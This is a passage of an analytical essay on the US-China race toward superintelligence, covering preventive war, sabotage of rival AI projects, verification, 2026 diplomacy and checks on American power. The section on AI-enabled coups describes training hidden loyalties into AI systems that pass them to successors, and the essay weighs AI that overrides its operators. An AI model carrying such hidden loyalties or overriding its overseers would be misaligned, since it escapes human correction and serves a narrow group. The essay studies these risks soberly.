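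Let $p$ be the chance, as Chinese leaders see it, that American superintelligence would leave China at America's mercy, and $L$ how bad that would be. Let $s$ be the chance that an attack would stop the American project for good, $n$ the chance that it would lead to nuclear war, and $N$ how bad that war would be. Waiting has an expected cost of $pL$, and attacking has an expected cost of $(1-s)pL + nN$. Attacking looks better if

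$n < \dfrac{s\,p\,L}{N}$

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that Chinese leaders put $p$ at 30% and $s$ at 50%, and think subjugation would be as bad as nuclear war. They would then accept up to a 15% risk of nuclear war. If they put the chance of subjugation at only 2%, they would accept at most a 1% risk.

American policy can affect these numbers, as it can affect enmity in the race models. A declared goal of dominance raises $p$, while a believable promise of non-interference lowers $L$. Katzke and Futerman think advocates of American superiority have already given China and Russia clear reason to worry. They cite Amodei's 2024 essay, in which he hoped that military superiority could lead to an "eternal 1991", referring to the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

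Katzke and Futerman don't expect a rival to begin with an all-out nuclear attack, since the American response would destroy what the rival was trying to protect. But the rival might believe it could keep a limited attack from escalating, whether it used hackers, conventional missiles or even a few small nuclear weapons. China officially promises never to use nuclear weapons first. Its recent nuclear build-up has cast some doubt on that promise, but China could keep the promise and still bomb a data centre with conventional weapons. Non-nuclear options may make an attack more likely, because they seem less likely to bring full retaliation.

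A race for a decisive advantage also goes against what the superpowers once agreed about nuclear stability. In 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union issued a joint statement on removing the incentives for a first nuclear strike, partly by favoring weapons that could survive one. A country that tries to make its rival's weapons vulnerable works against that aim, even if the attempt fails.

### Why it might not

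Leaders would have to believe superintelligence is possible before they fought or negotiated over it, and Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss it as science fiction. This complacency makes them less careful about losing control of AI but also less likely to start a war over it. Trying to convince the Chinese government to take superintelligence seriously is therefore risky, because leaders who think it would give them a decisive advantage but don't think it is dangerous have more reason to race or attack.

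Hackers may not be able to stop a large AI programme, and bombing data centres in America or China would mean attacking a nuclear power. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's "ostensibly harmless activity". They cite a 2025 RAND working paper by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash on the risks of preventive attack. An attack would make sense only if leaders expected a large and lasting shift in power and were confident they could prevent it without starting a war they couldn't stop.

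The history of nuclear weapons partly supports these doubts. American officials discussed attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, before China had a bomb, and decided against it. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

On the other hand, the United States ran a serious risk of nuclear war in 1962 over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Rendall and colleagues think China or America might do the same rather than accept a rival's decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AI were clearly going through an intelligence explosion. So the danger of preventive war is probably small now, but it could rise sharply late in the race, just when supporters of the lead-time argument want America to slow down.

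War could also start by mistake. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating the decision to launch nuclear weapons, and Rendall and colleagues think weaker states that are losing ground may be tempted to automate it again. A country might also enter a crisis without knowing that hackers had compromised its forces, so both sides could expect to win.

### Taiwan

Taiwan's factories make a large share of the world's advanced chips, and China claims the island as its own territory. A war there could cut off much of the chip supply that America's lead in compute depends on, even without an attack on American soil. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war.

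If Chinese companies bought the best Taiwanese-made chips, they would suffer from a war over Taiwan too, but export controls already keep many of those chips from them. The better the controls work, the less China has to lose if the factories stop. American chip policy could therefore weaken one of China's reasons to avoid a war. That doesn't mean China would invade to win an AI race, since a war would be enormously damaging to it in other ways.

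### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Sabotage is a less drastic option than war. It is central to *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. The paper describes mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a situation in which any country that makes an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence has its project disabled by rivals before it succeeds. Since every country can expect this, none has much to gain from trying.

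Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is named after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which either superpower could destroy the other even after being attacked. Under MAIM, a rival of a state seeking AI dominance could start by spying on its projects, then have an insider corrupt a training run, then hack a data centre or its power supply. If that failed, the rival could use missiles. Hendrycks and his co-authors think MAIM already describes the current situation, because large data centres are vulnerable and hard to hide.

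They also want to make the situation more stable. Governments would explain in advance what they would attack and how they might escalate. They would build data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people, and let rivals see enough of their AI projects to tell ordinary work from a bid for dominance.

If they are right, a crash programme for superintelligence would provoke attacks that stopped it. American policy alone couldn't then settle who was first, because each country would have something close to a veto over the other's programme. This might be good for human survival, since neither country could rush to superintelligence. But it depends on both countries knowing when to act, acting effectively and stopping short of war, and critics have doubts about all three.

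David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that for MAIM to work as deterrence, both sides would have to recognise the same forbidden line and have time to act after someone crossed it. An intelligence explosion makes a poor line, because a rival might not see it begin and might have only weeks to respond. The two countries could draw the line earlier, for example at a certain amount of compute. But they would then have to agree on a limit and check that both kept to it, so MAIM would start to resemble a treaty with sabotage as the penalty.

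Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argue in an essay that mutual sabotage "probably won't work". Like Kreps, they point to the difficulty of seeing a rival's progress. They add that a government can't be sure sabotage will do lasting damage, since a hacked company can repair its systems and restore its work from backups. Defenders of MAIM can reply that AI companies employ thousands of people and have poor security, so spies should be able to learn a good deal, and that a saboteur can strike more than once.

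The best-known case of digital sabotage suggests that such attacks might only delay a rival. Stuxnet, malicious software usually attributed to America and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them and its programme kept growing. Suppose China is seven months behind America in AI, and each successful attack sets America back two months. China would need four successful attacks to catch up, while American companies improved their defences after each one. It would also have to avoid being sabotaged in return.

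Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND have questioned the comparison between MAIM and nuclear deterrence. Under mutual assured destruction, a country attacks only in retaliation, whereas MAIM requires it to strike first, at a project that hasn't yet harmed anyone, which makes MAIM closer to preventive war. The reply is that most sabotage would be much milder than war, and that governments already hack one another without bombing one another. That is reasonable for the lower steps of the escalation ladder, but MAIM is only reliable if rivals would take the higher steps when the lower ones failed, and the higher steps could start a nuclear war.

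The better America protects its data centres from hackers and insiders, the fewer mild forms of sabotage a rival has left. Sabotage might also make AI more dangerous, because an attacker who corrupts a training run to make the model useless could instead produce a capable one with aims nobody chose.

MAIM is therefore more convincing as a warning to a country that wants dominance than as a plan for keeping the peace. China could have reason to try to stop an American project even if it weren't certain of succeeding.

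### The American nuclear monopoly

America has already won one race for a weapon that looked decisive, the atomic bomb. It was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and it tried to use its monopoly to bring them under international control.

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, President Harry Truman's appointee, presented an American plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage the most dangerous nuclear work, starting with the mining of uranium, and would inspect every country. No great power could veto the punishment of a country that cheated. America would give up its bombs only after the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted countries to ban and destroy their bombs before they settled the details of inspection.

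Each side asked the other to take the first risk. The American plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and give up its bomb programme while America still had bombs. The Soviet plan would have required America to give up its bombs without being able to check that the Soviet Union wasn't building any. In December ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the American plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan did not go into effect because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

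America's nuclear monopoly gave it surprisingly little control over the Soviet Union. Stalin blockaded West Berlin in 1948, when he still had no atomic bombs. Some people wanted America to use its advantage more forcefully, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who argued for threatening the Soviet Union with war if it refused international control of atomic weapons. Truman never made that threat. America had only about nine bombs in the middle of 1946 and about 50 two years later, and an attack on the Soviet Union might have led to a long war in Europe.

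Supporters of dominance can fairly answer that superintelligence might be far more useful than 50 bombs, since it might find hidden weapons sites and might defeat an army without killing millions of people. But they must then assume that America would use this power, or threaten to, before its rival caught up. Rendall and colleagues think Aschenbrenner makes a similar assumption. For his plan to work, America must reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive war, and then either intimidate China into accepting American terms or disarm it without unacceptable losses.

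While only the United States had nuclear weapons, the Soviet Union hurried to build its own rather than start a preventive war. Spies inside the Manhattan Project helped, and the first Soviet bomb closely followed an American design. This is probably the best guide to how China would react to an American lead in AI, at least until China thought defeat was close. A country that is losing can spy and speed up its own work without attacking its rival.

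### What an agreement could verify

The Baruch Plan failed partly because neither side trusted the other to keep its promises. Inspections could reduce that problem. Katzke and Futerman say inspections have historically worked when a weapon was easy to tell apart from civilian technology and wasn't part of the wider economy. Inspectors could then look for it without having to see everything else. Whether inspections would work for superintelligence therefore depends largely on whether a project to build it would stand out from ordinary AI work, as Katzke and Futerman expect.

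Some parts of AI development are much easier to check than others.

| What to check | How inspectors could do it | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Count them at the few factories that make them, then check where they go | Chips that companies have already bought, hidden or smuggled |
| Power use | Use satellites, heat images and electricity records | Small sites, and what the chips are doing |
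| Large training runs | Examine computer logs and repeat samples of the work | Runs that a company splits up or disguises as ordinary use |
| Better algorithms and stolen weights | Rely on whistleblowers and spies | Nearly everything |

A large training run is much harder to hide than a small one. Suppose a developer uses chips like Nvidia's H100, which needs about 1.4 kilowatts once servers and cooling are included, and gets 40% of each chip's top speed. Epoch AI's estimates then imply that training Grok 4 in three months would take about 160,000 chips and 225 megawatts, roughly what a small city uses. A government would find that very hard to hide. Training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in the same time would take under 2,000 chips and less than three megawatts, and the equipment would fit in an ordinary industrial building.

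Inspectors would therefore have a good chance of catching a country that used enormous amounts of compute to push far beyond existing models, but they would probably miss one that copied existing models a few months later. As algorithms improve, the smaller building will also be enough to train more dangerous models, so an agreement on compute would need to lower its limits over time.

Rendall and colleagues also ask whether states would accept the necessary monitoring. A list of every large data centre would reassure a rival but also give it a list of targets. American chip controls make monitoring harder still, because Chinese companies with smuggled chips have strong reason to hide them from inspectors.

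A promise about how armed forces use AI is even harder to check. An inspector could watch a human approve an attack, but the army could later remove that step from the software.

### Does strength bring China to the table?

Anthropic expects a large American lead to make China more willing to negotiate about safety. Others argue that a bid for dominance will drive China away from negotiations. In the autumn of 2026, the Trump administration partly tested both claims by talking to China about AI while insisting on American superiority.

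China's hostile reaction to Amodei's September essay supports the second claim. The Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026) reports that a senior Chinese security official accused "certain nations" of using their advantage in AI to hold back innovation elsewhere. But the foreign ministry spokesman who complained of fearmongering also called on all parties to work together.

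Less than two weeks later, China agreed to talks anyway. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in late September, the two countries decided to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. The White House called the talks that would follow the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng had led a first round in September, and that the two sides had set the next for 27 November.

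Trump made clear that he wanted little from the talks. In CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, he said that America is "not going to be putting on brakes" and that "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other". He put the lead at a year or more, longer than most estimates. His position is a problem for Anthropic's claim because, even if a large lead makes China more willing to negotiate, an agreement also needs America to give something up, and Trump treats the lead as a reason not to.

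Bessent was more positive in a speech on 10 November. He expected the two countries to share good methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". He wanted to prevent misunderstandings between the two systems but said nobody should have illusions about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing test methods could help both countries notice dangerous models without either having to slow down.

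Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a regional summit. Bessent announced the main result on television the next day. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports their agreement that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". This goes further than the November 2024 understanding between Xi and President Joe Biden, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons.

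If both armies followed the rule, an accidental war would be less likely. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included the rule. In China's account, published in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called only for the two countries to guard against AI's risks and keep it under human control. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how the rule would work or how anyone would monitor it.

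It is also unclear what counts as human involvement. A commander who has ten seconds to approve a machine's recommendation is involved but may not really be deciding. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's army wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its enemies can. An army with that aim has a reason to limit the time people have to review each decision.

The two leaders, joined by Vladimir Putin, also reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026) reports that Bessent described a "very robust discussion" about containing the growth of nuclear arsenals. China has been reluctant to go further. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) argues that three-way negotiations would be unfair and unrealistic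 while China's arsenal is so much smaller than the other two. China could make the same argument against any limit on AI that left America ahead.

America was tightening its chip controls at the same time. On 16 November it restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reports that a new chip rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, but Xi still gave Trump an unusually warm welcome. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero explains in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* that China "needs to stop this spiral of additional export controls".

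So American pressure didn't drive China away, and may have given it a reason to keep talking. But that reason is to get the controls relaxed, not to make AI safe. Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese political scientist quoted in the report on the summit's pomp, thinks China's aim was simply "to keep dragging things out and keep talking". If he is right, China's attendance at the talks shows little about whether it would accept a limit.

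Similarly, the Soviet Union agreed to a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests in 1963, when it was still far behind America in nuclear weapons. It agreed to limit its long-range missiles only in 1972, when it had roughly caught up. Like the hotline, an AI incident channel helps both sides in an emergency and doesn't require the weaker one to stay weaker. The Soviet example suggests that a large American lead doesn't rule out this kind of agreement, but that limits on capability may have to wait until the two sides are closer or the leader offers to give up part of its advantage.

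Trump seems to want to work with China to prevent accidents while keeping America's lead. On 20 November he said that the two countries could set up safeguards together, and that "whoever wins SI wins". Cui Fan, a Chinese trade scholar quoted in Global Times, also thinks this is what Washington wants. Such cooperation may be enough to set up a channel for communicating about incidents. But Trump has so far refused to slow down, so his approach doesn't test whether China would accept inspected limits on powerful AI if America did too.

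## Whether an American victory would be safe for everyone else

Suppose Trump gets what he wants, so that America wins without a war, its AI obeys, and no other country can resist it. Everyone else's safety then depends on who gives the AI its orders and whether anyone can stop them from giving bad ones.

### The case for trusting America

In his critique of racing, Mateusz separates the "beneficial US hegemony thesis" from the claims that America can get a decisive advantage and that it should race for one. The thesis is that, all else being equal, it would be good if the United States were the first country with such an advantage. That condition leaves out any war or accident the race might cause, so someone can accept the thesis and still oppose racing. Mateusz adds that its supporters tend not to say whom American hegemony would be good for. When pressed, they usually say American, Western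 or democratic values, or humans in general, and which of these they mean matters a lot to someone who lives in Brazil.

The best support for the thesis is that Americans can vote a government out, sue it, and read about its mistakes. In 1974 newspapers, courts and Congress forced President Richard Nixon from office.

America has also treated its allies fairly well. It helped rebuild West Germany and Japan, which became rich democracies and commercial competitors. When France told American troops to leave in 1966, they left. The Soviet Union, by contrast, sent tanks into Hungary and Czechoslovakia when those countries tried to act independently.

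Mateusz adds that America did not launch a nuclear strike on Moscow in the 1950s or attack Pyongyang in the early 2000s, and he uses this as evidence that it wouldn't attack China to keep a lead in AI. But the dominance argument depends on the winner stopping other countries from building dangerous AI. Citing American restraint to show that victory would be safe therefore makes it harder to argue that America would end the race by force.

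America was also restrained partly because attacking would have been dangerous. The Soviet Union could have overrun much of Western Europe, and North Korea could have shelled Seoul. Where the danger was smaller, America showed less restraint, and it helped to overthrow elected governments in Iran in 1953 and Guatemala in 1954. With a decisive advantage, America would face little risk in almost every intervention.

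Chris Hyams, a former chief executive of the jobs website Indeed who sits on the board of a group campaigning for AI guardrails, credits America with leading a great international collaboration on nuclear technology. But by his account in *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism* (Hyams, 2026), this came after the Soviet Union had the bomb. It is therefore better evidence of how America behaves towards a dangerous rival than of how it would behave without one.

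### When nobody is left to refuse

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe the main threat to these safeguards in "AI-enabled coups" (2025). Obedient machines could free an American leader, as well as a Chinese one, from depending on soldiers and officials who might refuse orders or talk to a journalist. Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways a small group could take advantage of this:

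- A head of state or company could replace staff with AI systems that are loyal to him personally and not to the law.
- Someone could train a hidden loyalty into AI systems that seem normal. If those systems helped to build later ones, they could pass the loyalty on, and the army might eventually deploy them.
- A few people could keep the most capable models to themselves, then use them to plan a coup, hack opponents or develop weapons.

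A simple calculation shows why numbers matter. If a plot needs $n$ people, and each has an independent chance $r$ of refusing or exposing it, the chance that nobody does is

$(1 - r)^n$

If $r$, the chance that any one person refuses or leaks, is only 2%, a plot that needs 200 people has about a 2% chance of avoiding any refusal or leak. If AI does most of the work and the plot needs only ten people, the chance is about 82%. These figures assume that people decide independently, which isn't really true, since soldiers often wait to see what others will do. But a plot that needs fewer people is still much safer for the plotters.

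The same automation could give America its lead over China. An army of obedient machines would be fast and cheap, so a government in a race would have good reason to build one even if nobody in it was planning a coup. The safeguards would therefore tend to weaken as the lead grew. Elections work only if the people with weapons accept the results, and courts need people to carry out their orders.

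Katzke and Futerman expect that one company, a project leader or part of the national security establishment would control a superintelligence. Secrecy would make whoever controlled it harder to restrain, because Congress and the press can't object to decisions they don't know about. Harry Truman learned the details of the Manhattan Project only after he became president.

Davidson and his co-authors also raise the related danger of emergency powers. A president could present the race with China as an emergency and use it to justify taking over AI companies or avoiding ordinary oversight. Congress can vote to end a national emergency, but the president can veto the vote, as Trump did in 2019 when Congress tried to end the emergency he had declared at the Mexican border.

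Katzke and Futerman argue that one remedy is a superintelligence that puts moral or constitutional principles above its operators' instructions, just as soldiers should refuse illegal orders. If nobody can find effective limits, they think the best remaining outcome may be "enlightened despotism", which is not what people usually mean by a victory for democracy.

But somebody has to choose the principles, and if they turn out to be wrong, AI that can refuse its operators is harder to correct. So a safeguard against tyranny could increase the risk of losing control of AI. Davidson and his co-authors would also audit AI systems for hidden loyalties and let several institutions use the most capable ones. That seems safer, but more people would learn the secrets and more would have to agree, which a government in a hurry will probably dislike.

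### American checks in practice

On 14 September 2026, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". This was his third rejection of AI safety regulation in three days, according to *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs* (Scribner, 2026). Scripps News' *Trump downplays need for AI guardrails as industry leaders call for regulation* reports that he also argued the government already has "tremendous criminal and regulatory power" over AI companies.

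He was talking about rules for companies, and didn't claim that courts or Congress couldn't restrain him. Still, relying on a president's judgment doesn't protect anyone if the president misuses AI. The White House Accord he signed with six companies two weeks later also covers only how companies supervise themselves.

The most revealing dispute has been between the Pentagon and Anthropic. According to a court petition by the company, the Pentagon began using Anthropic's Claude model in March 2025, then insisted that September on having it for "all lawful uses". The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* says the company agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

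The Pentagon would not let a private supplier dictate how it used the products it bought. In February 2026, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, designated the company a supply-chain risk and told military contractors to cut ties with it. The government had historically reserved that label for foreign adversaries.

Anthropic sued, and on 27 August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, called the designation "illegal and baseless". She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it in public. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* describes an internal Pentagon memorandum that gave Anthropic's contact with the press as the reason for raising the company's risk level.

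But the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under a second law, and a federal appeals court in Washington upheld that decision in September by two votes to one. The court found "ample support" for the label (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The full court may well agree to a rehearing, as it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

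The Pentagon has a reasonable point that in a democracy the law should decide what the army may do. People who fear unaccountable power shouldn't want a company's chief executive to have a veto. But the law barely covers mass surveillance with AI. Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, complains in Homeland Security Newswire's *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* that Congress has left Americans dependent on closed-door negotiations between the military and an AI company. A company can give up its restrictions in the next negotiation, or the government can buy from a competitor that has none.

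The dispute is good evidence that American courts still act independently, but also that they are slow. Lin's final ruling came six months after the designation, and the other case was still open in early December. If AI progress speeds up sharply, a court might rule on a system that the government replaced long before.

### Congress, the states and the voters

Congress could pass laws limiting the government's own AI. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes a provision that Senator Mark Kelly added to the annual defence bill so that humans keep authority over lethal force. By July a Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Such rules bind the Pentagon only if the final law includes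 them.

Most other proposals give the government more power over companies. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most expensive models to be able to shut them down, and the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown after a serious incident. Penalties for defying an emergency order would reach $20 million a day. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers only systems that companies offer to others, so it would not cover the unreleased OpenAI model behind the Hugging Face break-in.

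The bill could help stop a company from abusing its AI. It would do nothing to stop a president, and could even give him another way to pressure companies, since the department answers to him. A broader bill that includes support for AI whistleblowers comes closer to addressing what Davidson and his co-authors worry about, because whistleblowers can expose a plot by a company or the government.

At the state level, California enacted a law in September 2025 that requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and protects employees who report serious dangers. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act as introduced would stop states from adding new obligations on reporting, audits and transparency, though one of its sponsors has since proposed keeping state laws that are stricter than the federal one. States can protect people who speak out about a company, but they have no authority over the Pentagon.

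Elections have been the strongest check so far. In November 2026, the Democrats won both houses of Congress, with at least 259 House seats to 173 and 56 Senate seats to 44. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that incoming committee leaders have promised to investigate AI companies, surveillance and the ties between the White House and the industry. In one exit poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote.

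Trump can still veto what the new Congress passes. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of the votes in each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes, so the Democrats would need many Republican votes. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports some bipartisan interest but calls the scope and timing of any laws uncertain.

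Congress can sometimes act against a president's wishes. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House backing, successfully lobbied Congress to drop limits on chip sales from the defence bill. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that by early December 2026 lawmakers were close to including tougher limits. But oversight depends on a separation between government and industry, and that separation is sometimes weak. When Nvidia's chief executive resigned in November, Trump lobbied the company's board directly, and the chief executive was back in his job 11 days later.

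### How it looks from outside

Foreigners get little protection from any of this. They can't vote in American elections, and even the surveillance ban that Anthropic fought for protects only Americans.

The Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) found that across 25 countries, a median of 37% trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 27% for China and 53% for the European Union. Pew asked about regulation, not about one country ruling the rest, so the results are only limited evidence of how people would feel about American dominance. They suggest that people would prefer America to China but would rather not depend on either.

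Some allied leaders want to avoid that choice. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, told the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that his country was working on AI with other democracies so that it would not have to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers". Hyperscalers are the companies with the largest data centres. In July 2025, India, Brazil and South Africa joined the other BRICS countries in calling for the United Nations to be at the centre of AI governance. China and Russia also belong to BRICS, so the statement partly reflects their interests, but non-aligned countries have their own reasons to want a say.

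Allies have some influence over America for now because it relies on Taiwan's chip factories and on chipmaking machines from the Dutch company ASML. Even so, measures before Congress would restrict ASML's sales to China, which the company expects to make up about 20% of this year's revenue. If superintelligence let America make everything it needs at home, allies would lose much of that influence.

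### The comparison with a one-party state

Defenders of American dominance can accept most of these criticisms. They reply that the alternative is a victory for the Chinese Communist Party, not for an ideal democracy. In China, no company could sue the armed forces over surveillance and win, and no opposition party could take control of the legislature.

This is strong as an argument about freedom. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that a victorious America would have a 50% chance of staying free and letting others be free, and a victorious China a 10% chance. Anyone who had to choose between them should choose America, even with a 50% chance that it would fail. The comparison is less useful if there are other possibilities, such as a world in which neither country dominates and several powers restrain one another, because American dominance would have to be better than those too.

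The reply is much less relevant to survival, because a democratic government can also lose control of its AI. To make it an argument about survival, its defenders have to show that free countries handle dangerous technology more safely.

This argument has some merit. Soviet engineers found in 1983 that lowering the control rods in reactors like Chernobyl's could briefly raise the power. The operating instructions at Chernobyl left out this flaw, which contributed to the disaster in 1986. In America, by contrast, Coxon could resign and publicly criticise his employer, and outside researchers could examine OpenAI's safeguards and publish the flaws they found.

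That advantage depends on openness. A secret government crash programme would lose much of it, because staff could go to prison for talking about problems they noticed, and outside researchers would never see the system. Supporters of an American victory who care about survival therefore have a reason to oppose the kind of project that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended in 2024, if it were as secret as the original Manhattan Project.
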